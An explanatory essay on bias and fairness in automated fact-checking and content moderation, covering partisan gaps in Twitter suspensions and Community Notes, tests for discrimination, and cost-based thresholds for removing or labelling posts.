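In Bangladesh, social media rumors that someone has insulted the majority's religion have often fueled attacks on Hindus, as Das and colleagues describe. Suppose a false rumor of this kind names the keepers of a temple in a small town. Neumann and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into three stages, and the rumor could be missed at any of them.

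The first stage is choosing which claims to check. Software scores each claim on its wording and on data such as likes and shares, and only high-scoring claims go further. Developers often train this software on people's opinions of what would interest the general public. A rumor that matters a lot in one district may get few shares nationally, and raters from the majority may not see why it is dangerous. The training material can also be narrow. Developers trained one early system on political speeches, which are unlikely to contain many rumors about temples.

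If the rumor passes, software looks for evidence. It may search the web or a collection of earlier fact-checks, which may include nothing about this town. To avoid unreliable pages, some systems keep only sources with a good credibility rating. One, FAKTA, takes its ratings from a crowdsourced database of about 4,300 sources. A local Hindu group that has spoken to the temple's keepers might have the best evidence but no rating. Its website might also rank low in search results because few people visit it.

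In the third stage, software classifies each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and combines the results into a verdict. If there are no relevant documents, it has no basis for calling the claim false, so the post may stay up without a label. Some systems don't check evidence and instead analyze the writing style, the publisher and how the post spreads. They could easily miss a calmly worded falsehood from a popular page.

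A language model might judge a claim from what it learned in training, but its knowledge is uneven too. *ListQA* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers are lists of facts. The models did best on material about the Americas and Europe and worst on material about Africa and Asia, whatever their size or developer. North American material made up 78% of the test, so the overall score largely hid the gap.

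Asking a panel of ordinary people to judge claims risks leaving out minorities. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople reached verdicts close to those of professional fact-checkers, but most of the claims were about American politics. In Bangladesh, a panel balanced by political party could still have no Hindu members.

Modest disadvantages at each stage compound. Suppose 80% of falsehoods about the majority pass each stage, compared with 60% of those about a minority. After three stages, the system has caught 51% of the first kind and 22% of the second. Falsehoods about the minority are only a quarter less likely to pass any one stage, but 58% less likely to end in a correct verdict. Checking only the accuracy of the final verdicts would miss most of this difference, because claims dropped at the first two stages never receive a verdict.

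### Where the fact-checkers are

Automated systems rely on human fact-checkers, who work mostly in richer regions, for earlier verdicts and training data. Using counts from the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research center that tracks fact-checkers, Neumann and colleagues calculated in 2022 that North America had about 136 fact-checking organizations per billion people and Asia about 19.

The lab has since published higher counts for most regions. The table uses counts from *With half the planet going to the polls in 2024, fact-checking sputters* (Stencel and Ryan, 2024) for North America and Asia, and from *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) for the other regions. The last column divides these counts by the populations in the 2022 paper.

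| Region | Per billion people, 2022 paper | Later count of projects | Per billion people, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 133 | 139 (end of 2024) | about 185 |
| North America | 136 | 90 (2023) | about 150 |
| South America | 90 | 38–39 (2022–2024) | about 90 |
| Africa | 25 | 66–67 (2022–2024) | about 48 |
| Asia | 19 | 124–130 (2021–2023) | about 27 |

By this estimate, North America has five to six times as many projects per person as Asia. The 2022 paper's figure of 87 Asian projects was probably too low or out of date, because the lab now counts 124 for 2021. Asia's total has since declined slightly, so the narrower gap does not mean that Asia has been catching up since 2022.

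The regional pattern has probably changed little since these counts. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) found 437 active projects in 116 countries on June 1, 2026. More than 30 had stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 had started, but every region except Australia lost a similarly small number.

Coverage by language is thinner than the regional figures suggest. *Community Notes* (2025) examined 185 organizations affiliated with the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the field. Of these, 59 wrote mainly in English, and 24 other languages were each the main language of only one organization. Other organizations may publish some work in those languages, since about 61% of the network's members published in more than one language in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier.

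Even where fact-checkers exist, many are short of money. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of organizations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and 38% had cut staff during the year. Fewer organizations than in 2024 covered each topic in the survey, including public health and social issues. More than a third of organizations said that AI tools poorly supported languages other than English.

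A fact-check protects people on a platform only if the platform uses it. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users, so the many American fact-checking projects now do less for Facebook's American users. Many of the programs Meta funds in other countries were still running in June 2026, "at least for now", according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026). Of the participating organizations that answered the network's survey, 38% got more than half their income from Meta. If Meta ended those programs too, some languages could lose their only certified fact-checker.

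## Unequal removals under a neutral misinformation rule

Conservatives in the United States have long complained that platforms punish them for their politics, and conservatives in the US survey reported losing more content and accounts than moderates. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) note in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both cited bias against Republicans as a reason for dropping professional fact-checkers on X and Meta's platforms. But a higher rate of punishment is good evidence of bias only if a neutral rule would punish both sides about equally.

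### The argument from unequal behavior

A rule is politically neutral, in the sense used here, if it attaches the same penalty to the same conduct whichever side the user supports. The argument that such a rule can still punish one side more has three premises:

1. Users on one side share more low-quality news than users on the other.
2. The platform applies a neutral rule that penalizes sharing low-quality news.
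3. No other difference between the two sides cancels out the effect.

A platform that enforces the rule neutrally will therefore penalize more users on the side that shares more misinformation, just as different base rates produce different removal rates under the same classifier. A gap in penalties doesn't show whether the platform is biased, because a neutral platform and a biased one would both produce a gap.

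*Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, a 2020 paper, found a stronger association between partisanship and misinformation among conservative Twitter users than among liberal ones. It concluded that platforms trying to be politically "balanced" in their countermeasures were relying on a false equivalence and were therefore biased, "at least at the current time". This conclusion assumes that fairness means treating the same conduct alike, so someone who wants equal outcomes for both parties would reject it even if they accepted the findings.

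### Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election

The best-known evidence comes from *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), published in Nature. The researchers randomly sampled 9,000 Twitter users from 100,000 who had shared hashtags about the US presidential election in October 2020. Half the sample had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They examined what each user had shared in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. It had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

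To measure the quality of the news users shared, the researchers chose 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Because critics might consider fact-checkers biased, the researchers also collected ratings from 970 laypeople, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By the laypeople's ratings, the median Trump user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user.

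According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the lay panel gave relatively high ratings to two conservative outlets, the New York Post and the Daily Mail, as well as to the New York Times and ABC News. It gave the lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News. Trump users still shared far more links to low-quality sites when the researchers counted only the Republicans' ratings, so Democratic raters cannot have created the difference.

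Seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023 also linked conservatism to sharing low-quality news. They included Facebook sharing by survey respondents in 2016 and Twitter sharing by another group in 2018. In a survey experiment in 16 countries, conservatives shared clearly false claims about Covid-19 more often than liberals did. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one election, although most of the evidence on what people actually shared comes from the United States.

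The researchers then calculated the effect of a neutral rule on the 9,000 Twitter users. If every link to a low-quality site had carried a 1% risk of suspension, whoever shared it, Twitter would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump users as Biden users, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. The result was equivalent when they used the fact-checkers' ratings instead.

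The ratio of 2.41 is lower than one might expect from a fourfold difference in links, partly because Twitter can suspend an account only once. Under this rule, a user who shares n low-quality links is suspended with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 9.6% for 10 links and 33.1% for 40, a ratio of about 3.5. For 100 and 400 links, it is 63.4% and 98.2%, a ratio of only about 1.5. A lower risk per link would bring the result closer to the ratio between the two groups' average numbers of links. The difference between 2.41 and the actual 4.4 is therefore not a measure of how much bias contributed.

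### Why Twitter suspended the accounts

The study shows that a neutral rule could have produced a large gap, but not that Twitter applied one. The 1% rule is hypothetical, and the data show which users lost their accounts but not why. Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not rule out bias.

Other kinds of enforcement may have contributed to the gap. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* reports that Twitter rarely removed accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation during the election, but removed several after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The researchers who measured the gap checked for suspensions in July 2021, so their count includes that period. *Global Misinformation Spillovers in the Vaccination Debate* concludes that the suspensions around the attack reduced vaccine misinformation more than Twitter's own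 Covid-19 policies did. A crackdown prompted by the attack would have affected far more Trump supporters than Biden supporters, whatever news they shared.

The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias* reports that Trump users' accounts were also more likely to be bots, so a neutral rule against automated accounts would have widened the gap too.

Political orientation and sharing habits were so closely related in the study that it is hard to separate their effects on suspension. A moderator who disliked Trump supporters and one who disliked fake news would have suspended many of the same people. The study therefore cannot support the firm conclusion of Techdirt, a technology blog, that accounts were suspended for "sharing nonsense, not political ideology". The same problem applies to a chart caption reproduced in Iyer (2024), *New Studies Shed Light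 on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, stating that political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension. Twitter's internal records of why it suspended each account would be much better evidence.

The study also doesn't show that conservatives are by nature more inclined to share falsehoods. They may have seen more falsehoods, perhaps because prominent conservatives were sharing more at the time. The users in the sample were unusually active in politics and don't represent Americans in general. David Rand, one of the researchers, said their basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

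### How Community Notes selects a note

Studies of misinformation usually rely on professional fact-checkers or academics, who may lean left. Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, can be used to test whether such a bias explains the political gap. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says it shows a note to the public only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

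The pilot, which Twitter called Birdwatch, originally published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A group that supplied most of the raters could therefore publish notes that only its own side liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter, known as a bridging algorithm. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

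A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The two viewpoints are positions on a single scale, with zero in the middle. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone, without data on raters' party affiliation, and places people who rate notes alike near each other. The last term raises the prediction when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Publication depends only on the note's helpfulness, which is the part of its support that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. In the 2022 version, helpfulness had to reach 0.40.

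Suppose the average rating is 0.4 and all raters are equally lenient. All 90 raters on the left find a note helpful, and none of the 10 on the right do. With 90% support, the note would have passed the old test. But a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint term of 0.5 fit the ratings exactly, since the predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. The note stays hidden because its helpfulness is too low. If 90% of each side had found the note helpful, its viewpoint term would be zero and its helpfulness would be 0.5, which is enough for publication.

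The algorithm also shrinks its estimates toward zero, with a penalty five times as heavy on helpfulness estimates as on viewpoint estimates. It therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note needs approval from across the viewpoint scale to earn a high score. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they considered publishing a poor note worse than missing a good one. X has since added models and checks, but each model still represents viewpoint on a single scale.

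This design partly addresses the objection that fact-checkers are biased. If most contributors were Democrats, they could propose more notes on Republicans' posts but could not publish those notes without support from people who usually disagree with them. In Twitter's survey experiment, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, with no significant difference between the parties. But close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats.

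Neither party clearly dominates among Community Notes contributors. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi et al., 2026) estimated raters' politics from how they rated notes on Republican and Democratic posts. Raters leaned slightly Democratic overall, but the most active tenth leaned Republican. About 20% of raters cast 80% of all ratings. When X's published algorithm was rerun without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or 3%, lost their public status. A note's publication can therefore depend on a few raters, but this doesn't show that either party benefits overall.

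### Notes on Republican and Democratic posts

Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 English-language notes that contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They used two existing methods to infer the politics of each post's author from the accounts the author followed. If the methods disagreed or one gave no result, they had a language model read the author's recent tweets.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
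|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes because contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on them and each proposed note was about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful. When the researchers used only one of the two methods for inferring politics, the overall ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

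Republicans posting more does not seem to explain the gap. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language tweets, Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the Republican share had risen considerably since Musk bought the platform.

Renault and colleagues also argue that the contributors' politics cannot explain the result. A note is published only if raters with different viewpoints agree on it, so if Democratic contributors had targeted Republicans, the partisan gap should have been smaller among published notes than among proposed ones. Instead, it grew from 1.5 among proposed notes to 2.3 among published ones. Partisan conflict can generate many notes that never win broad support. For example, contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's tweets, and raters approved only 13.

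This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the bias objection, but it leaves another explanation open. A note usually needs support from some raters who share the poster's political leaning. If Republicans were more willing to correct their own side, notes on their posts would succeed more often even if both parties shared equally many falsehoods. Suppose each party publishes 1,000 false posts and each post gets one accurate note. If right-leaning raters accept 30% of the corrections to their side and left-leaning raters accept 20%, X would publish 300 notes on Republicans' posts and 200 on Democrats' posts. Someone who saw only the number of published notes could not tell this from a real difference in how many falsehoods each party shared.

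Contributors also choose which posts to examine. *Request a Note* (2025) found partisan gaps between the posts that users asked contributors to check and those that received notes. The gaps could reflect contributors' preference for challenging opponents, or real differences in how much each side misleads. Even if a bridging algorithm rejects unfair notes, it can't add missing ones, a problem that *Community Notes* describes as a bias of omission.

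Many notes that people write also never appear, especially on divisive subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analyzed 212.9 million ratings and found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. It also found a second kind of disagreement among raters, besides the political one, and interpreted it as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, the share published fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as this second disagreement grew. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but others may have corrected falsehoods that people who distrust official sources would not accept as false.

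DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes 29 posts that spread an election rumor during the 2026 mayoral race and drew about 25 million views in total. Contributors wrote 60 notes on these posts, and 51 of the notes debunked the rumor, citing sources such as the county's official results, but none of the 60 reached the public. A count like Renault and colleagues' may therefore miss falsehoods that one side firmly believes. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 2.3, depending on which party has more such falsehoods.

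### Objections to the definition of misinformation

Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes misinformation as a "vague, subjective, and highly contested category" that can disguise bias against particular opinions. The Republican-only ratings largely answer this objection for the Twitter study, because Republicans distrusted the sites that Trump users shared more often. But people who agree that a site is untrustworthy may still disagree about whether users should lose their accounts for linking to it. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) asked a politically balanced panel what platforms should do about 368 news articles, and the panel reached no consensus on many of them.

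Site ratings are also a crude measure of what a user posted, since unreliable sites can publish true stories and reputable newspapers can make mistakes. A user may link to a false article to mock it. Laypeople may distrust a site mainly because they have never heard of it. Renault and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of posts contain links, so site ratings miss false claims in plain text or images. Community Notes avoids much of this problem because raters consider a note on a particular post. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on the direction of the gap makes that finding more credible.

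Neither method determines which falsehoods a platform should moderate, and that choice can considerably change the size of the gap. The table uses Renault and colleagues' figures for helpful notes on each topic. The last column is the Republican share divided by the Democratic share.

| Topic | Share on Republicans' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 81.9% | 4.5 |
| Politics | 73.3% | 2.7 |
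| Science | 68.8% | 2.2 |
| Economy | 63.7% | 1.8 |
| Other topics | 66.9% | 2.0 |

Even with neutral enforcement, a platform that acted only on health misinformation would penalize Republicans' posts 4.5 times as often as Democrats', and one that acted only on economic misinformation would penalize them 1.8 times as often. Republicans had the larger share in every category, so the choice of topic affects the size of the gap more than its direction, at least in this period.

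Platforms concentrated on particular topics. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025) recounts that in 2020 and 2021, most platforms used authorities such as the World Health Organization and local election offices to decide what counted as misinformation about Covid-19 and the US election. A rule against false claims of election fraud will usually affect the losing side more. After the 2016 election, for example, Democrats were presumably more likely than Republicans to share dubious explanations for Hillary Clinton's defeat. A platform could also choose a neutral-sounding rule because its managers know which party it will hurt, and equal enforcement would not reveal that motive.

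Mosleh and colleagues defend unequal effects by arguing that reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate goal for a platform. This defense is stronger for a rule against claims that people across the political spectrum consider false than for a rule that depends on a disputed judgment. A platform that relies on it also needs a reason for its choice of topics, such as the harm that false medical advice can do.

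### Comparing precision between groups

Researchers traditionally test decisions for bias in two ways, both developed outside content moderation. One, the benchmark test, compares decision rates for people who are similar in relevant ways. Macpherson, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes a 2020 study that did this for YouTube. Comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear than those under left-leaning ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as misinformation, extreme content and dislikes.

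A benchmark test can mislead if researchers leave out something that legitimately affected the decisions. It can also hide bias if they adjust for something that is itself biased. For example, if left-leaning viewers disliked videos just for being conservative, adjusting for dislikes would make moderation that followed those dislikes look neutral.

The economist Gary Becker proposed an alternative, the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about different groups turn out to be right. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains the idea with bank loans. The equivalent in moderation is to compare precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rule. If a platform removes one party's posts on weaker evidence, a larger share of those removals should be mistakes. Researchers need to know whether each removed post broke the rule, but not everything the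 platform considered.

The success rates of proposed notes can serve as a rough outcome test of the contributors. If contributors had proposed notes on Republicans' posts on weaker evidence, those notes should have succeeded less often than notes on Democrats' posts. Instead, 10.41% of the notes on Republicans' posts succeeded, compared with 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. Taken at face value, this suggests that contributors are more willing to challenge Democrats on weak evidence.

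But the test can give the wrong answer, because one group's removed posts may lie further above the threshold than another's. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose two parties' most suspicious posts have these chances of breaking a rule:

| Chance of breaking the rule | Party A's posts | Party B's posts |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 100 |
| 65% | 300 | 100 |
| 95% | 100 | 300 |

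The platform applies a threshold of 0.6 to everyone and removes 400 posts from each party. Of these removals, 290 of Party A's (72.5%) and 350 of Party B's (87.5%) are correct. The outcome test suggests bias against Party A, but both parties faced the same threshold. The rates differ because Party B had more flagrant violations.

Suppose the platform then discriminates against Party B by lowering that party's threshold to 0.5. It removes another 100 posts, of which 55 break the rule, and precision for Party B falls to 81%. That is still higher than Party A's 72.5%, so the test still wrongly indicates discrimination against Party A. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a similar example with police searches. Officers search drivers in one group when the chance of guilt is at least 25% and drivers in another when it is at least 30%, but searches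 of the first group, which is treated more strictly, succeed more often.

The same problem affects the figures for Community Notes. Contributors may challenge Democrats on weaker evidence, or they may apply one standard to everyone and find more flagrant falsehoods among Republicans' posts.

A platform can avoid the problem by comparing only posts scored right at the threshold, as Facebook's researchers did. Outsiders rarely have the scores, but they can use a threshold test, which estimates each group's threshold and distribution of risk together. Researchers have applied it to traffic stops across the United States, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018). The test needs both the rate of decisions and the share that were correct, and *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) shows how it infers the thresholds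 from them. Different combinations of thresholds and distributions can produce the same rates, so the estimates also depend on the statistical model.

The study includes suspension rates for the 9,000 Twitter accounts but no judgment of whether each suspension was correct. An outcome test or a threshold test would require reviewers to examine the suspended accounts and agree on which ones had broken Twitter's rules.

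## Weighing missed misinformation against wrongly removed speech

A platform is rarely certain that a post is false. How sure it should be before removing one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost rule

Let p be the calibrated probability that a post is harmful misinformation, H the harm of leaving such a post up, and S the cost of removing a legitimate post. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × H, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S. Removal costs less when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, which rearranges to:

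p > S / (S + H)

If S is 1 and H is 4, the threshold is 0.2. The earlier example, which gave a wrong removal four times the weight of a miss, had a threshold of 0.8. A threshold of 0.2 is stricter than it may look, because four in five posts that score just above it are legitimate. At that score, the platform wrongly removes four posts for each harmful falsehood it stops.

Bakalar and colleagues derive the same rule from a medical example. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving unnecessary chemotherapy, a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 20% chance of having the disease. In their spam example, a wrong removal counts ten times as much as a miss, so the threshold is 0.91. In the medical example, either mistake harms the same patient. On a platform, a wrong removal mainly harms the author, while a missed falsehood mainly harms readers and the people the post is about.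 The ratio of H to S is therefore partly a decision about whose interests come first, and Bakalar and colleagues want companies to make that decision openly.

The formula does not include the author's group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that if scores are calibrated for each group and each type of error does the same harm in every group, the threshold that minimizes total harm is the same for every group, whatever their base rates.

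### Adding a label

Suppose the platform can also label a post. The label prevents 40% of the harm if the post is misinformation, and causes 0.2 units of harm if the post is legitimate. If p is the probability that the post is misinformation, the expected harm from labeling it is 0.6 × 4 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p), or 0.2 + 2.2p. The expected harm is 4p if the platform leaves the post alone and 1 − p if it removes the post.

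| Probability of misinformation | Cost of leaving it | Cost of labeling it | Cost of removing it | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 | Leave |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Label |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.70 | Remove |

Labeling a post has a lower expected loss than leaving it alone when 1.8p exceeds 0.2, which means p is above about 0.11. Removing the post has a lower expected loss than labeling it when 3.2p exceeds 0.8, which means p is above 0.25. The platform should therefore leave posts alone when p is below about 0.11, label them when p is between that and 0.25, and remove the rest.

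The option to label posts helps some authors and hurts others. Posts scoring between 0.2 and 0.25 now stay up with a warning instead of being removed. Posts scoring between 0.11 and 0.2 now get a warning they would not otherwise have carried, and more than four in five of them are legitimate. If the label averted less than 20% of the harm and its drawbacks stayed the same, it would never be the action with the lowest expected loss.

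### When one threshold is wrong for a group

The rule assumes that p is right. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 of a community's posts a score of 0.3 when the true probability is 0.1, perhaps because it misreads the community's dialect. The platform removes them all. That does 900 units of harm, one for each legitimate post, whereas leaving them up would have done 400, so the threshold adds 500 units of harm. In another community, where the true probability is 0.3, removing 1,000 posts does 700 units of harm and leaving them up would have done 1,200, so the same threshold prevents 500 units of harm.

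The opposite mistake leaves people unprotected. If falsehoods in a poorly resourced language score 0.1 when the true probability is 0.3, the platform leaves them up without even a label.

In both cases the platform can recalibrate the scores, so that 0.3 becomes 0.1 for the first community, or set a separate score threshold with the same effect. Bakalar and colleagues call the actual probability of a violation at the score threshold the "implied threshold". Holding every community to the same implied threshold may require different score thresholds.

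To measure the implied threshold, Facebook's researchers looked at posts scoring on either side of the cut-off, because few score exactly at it. Low scores are much more common than high ones, so a simple average of these posts would understate the probability of a violation at the cut-off. The researchers instead fitted a line that gave the most weight to the posts nearest the cut-off.

The harms of moderation errors can also differ between communities. Suppose a volunteer's page is the main source of flood warnings and medical advice in a small immigrant community's language. The harm of removing a legitimate post there might be 4 instead of 1, which would raise the removal threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. But H, the harm of leaving a false post up, may also be greater there, since readers have nowhere else to check it. If H also quadruples, to 16, the threshold returns to 0.2. A community's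 dependence on a source therefore justifies leniency only if it raises the harm of losing legitimate posts proportionally more than the harm of leaving false ones up.

The case for labeling such a page depends on how much harm a mistaken label does. With S and H both at 4 and the harm of a mistaken label still at only 0.2, a label is the best action for any probability between 0.11 and 0.61. If the harm is 0.8 because the page is the community's main source of advice, that range shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.57.

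S also depends on how quickly a platform corrects its mistakes. For example, a flood warning is useless if it is restored a week later. Constantin reports that people wrongly banned by Meta's AI can often appeal only to AI.

### The case for and against separate thresholds

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a fair procedure sets its thresholds to give due weight to the interests of everyone exposed to its mistakes. He therefore thinks a group harmed more by errors should have its own threshold. Bakalar and colleagues also allow separate thresholds, as long as the people responsible for policy explicitly decide to use them. Separate thresholds are also easy to adopt, because a platform can change them without retraining its classifier.

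Other work uses separate thresholds to equalize a statistic across groups. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows that separate thresholds can give groups the same precision, within limits set by their base rates and highest scores. The method in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) derives a threshold from each group's score distribution so that every group has the same overall rate of positive decisions, which in moderation would mean equal removal rates.

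Long argues that equalizing false positive rates is not a good reason to set separate thresholds for different groups. In Long's hypothetical example, officials use COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. Equalizing the rates would still require a higher threshold for black defendants, but this would now harm them, because some would miss out on money that white defendants with the same risk received.

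Bakalar and colleagues add a platform-specific objection to equalizing the rates of missed violations across groups. Members of a group could flood the site with obvious harassment that the software easily catches, which would lower their group's miss rate. The company would then have to become more lenient toward the group's other posts to restore equality.

These arguments are persuasive against equalizing error rates for its own sake, but not against correcting a score that is wrong for a dialect or recognizing that some removals do more harm than others. The practical objections apply in those cases too. Bakalar and colleagues say that Facebook rarely collected or inferred users' race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and they warn that inferring such traits could increase mistakes about who belongs to a group by orders of magnitude. A lenient threshold for a group would also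 encourage other people to pose as members.

A platform can avoid some of these problems by tying the threshold to circumstances instead of identity. It usually knows a post's language, so it can recalibrate scores by language. It could also require more certainty before removing posts from any page that is one of the few sources of safety information in its area. Dialect is harder to adjust for, because software has to infer it from the text.

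Changing a threshold also can't help when a classifier is unable to distinguish a group's true posts from its false ones. If nearly all of a community's posts score 0.3, whether true or false, any threshold will either remove almost all of them or leave almost all of them up. The only real remedy is then better training data.

### Claims that later became open questions

In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, which it classed as a false claim. It stopped in May 2021, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one.

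The episode shows why p should be the probability that a post makes a false claim, not the probability that it contradicts the current official position. This means p must reflect uncertainty about both what the post says and whether it is false. Suppose software is 95% sure that a post makes a certain claim, and the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the claim is false. Then p is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. A company that treated the official position as certain would use 0.95.

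A routine calibration check would not reveal the mistake if reviewers label posts by comparing them with the official list, because the check would then measure only agreement with the list. The scores would look perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the posts scored at 0.95 would match it.

Correcting p is not enough to protect open questions, because at 0.57 the post is still far above the threshold of 0.2. A stronger reason to leave it up is that S is higher for such claims. Errors about individual posts are usually scattered across many subjects, but here there is a 40% chance that the claim is true and that the platform has suppressed one side of an ongoing debate. It may also have removed the discussion through which people would have learned that the claim was true. If S is 6 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the post stays up. With the label from the earlier example, it stays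 up with a warning, which would have to describe the claim as disputed rather than false.

Measures milder than removal can also do harm if they are badly timed. In October 2020, about three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook reduced the distribution of a New York Post article about Hunter Biden's laptop while waiting for fact-checkers to review it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the company should not have demoted the article. The demotion was temporary, but the article mattered to voters mainly in the weeks before the election.

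### How people weigh the two errors

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues asked 2,564 Americans whether they would remove posts that opposed vaccination or denied the Holocaust, climate change or the result of an election, and whether they would penalize the accounts that posted them. The researchers varied the details of each case.

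Kozyreva and colleagues found that most respondents preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech, though preferences differed significantly along political lines. Respondents were more willing to remove posts and suspend accounts when the consequences were severe, as the cost rule predicts, since severity raises H. They were also more willing when the user had posted misinformation before. A repeat offense doesn't make the post more harmful, so respondents may have wanted to deter or punish the user as well as limit the damage.

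The survey doesn't show what ratio of H to S people would choose, because its posts were misinformation by design. With p close to 1, the rule would favor removal at almost any ratio. Respondents who still refused to remove them must have seen harm in removing even a false post. The rule can include this harm as F, which changes the threshold to S / (S + H − F). Someone for whom F is at least as large as H would never remove anything. With S at 1, H at 4 and F at 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

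To find people's ratio, researchers would have to ask them how many legitimate posts they would give up to stop one harmful falsehood. Their answers might depend on whose posts would be removed. A majority whose posts are rarely removed by mistake has little reason to put a high value on S.

### Measures that reduce false sharing

A platform can also try to discourage people from sharing falsehoods. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, compared four ways of doing this in a randomized experiment during the 2022 US midterm campaign. They showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two of them false, and asked whether they wanted to share one on their own accounts.

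One group had to click once more to confirm. Another saw a warning to think carefully because a lot of false news was circulating. A third was told that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had checked the two false tweets, and was given a link. A fourth had to rate the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets before deciding. The table gives the approximate share of each group that chose a false or a true tweet.

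| Measure | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% |
| Extra click | 24% | No effect |
| General warning | 17% | 38% |
| Fact-check | 14% | 22% |
| Rating the tweets first | 14% | No effect |

The fact-check cut the sharing of false tweets by about half, but it also cut the sharing of true tweets by about a quarter, although it concerned only the false ones. The general warning cut false sharing by about 41% and increased true sharing, which is why Guriev and colleagues rank it as the most effective measure. Part of the increase may be substitution, since participants who decided against a false tweet could choose a true one instead. They could pick only one tweet, whereas people on a real feed can share both or neither.

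Everyone sees the warning before sharing anything, so it doesn't rely on a classifier to flag suspicious posts. This is a further advantage for communities whose posts are misclassified. The results are averages, though, and the warning may work better in some communities than in others.

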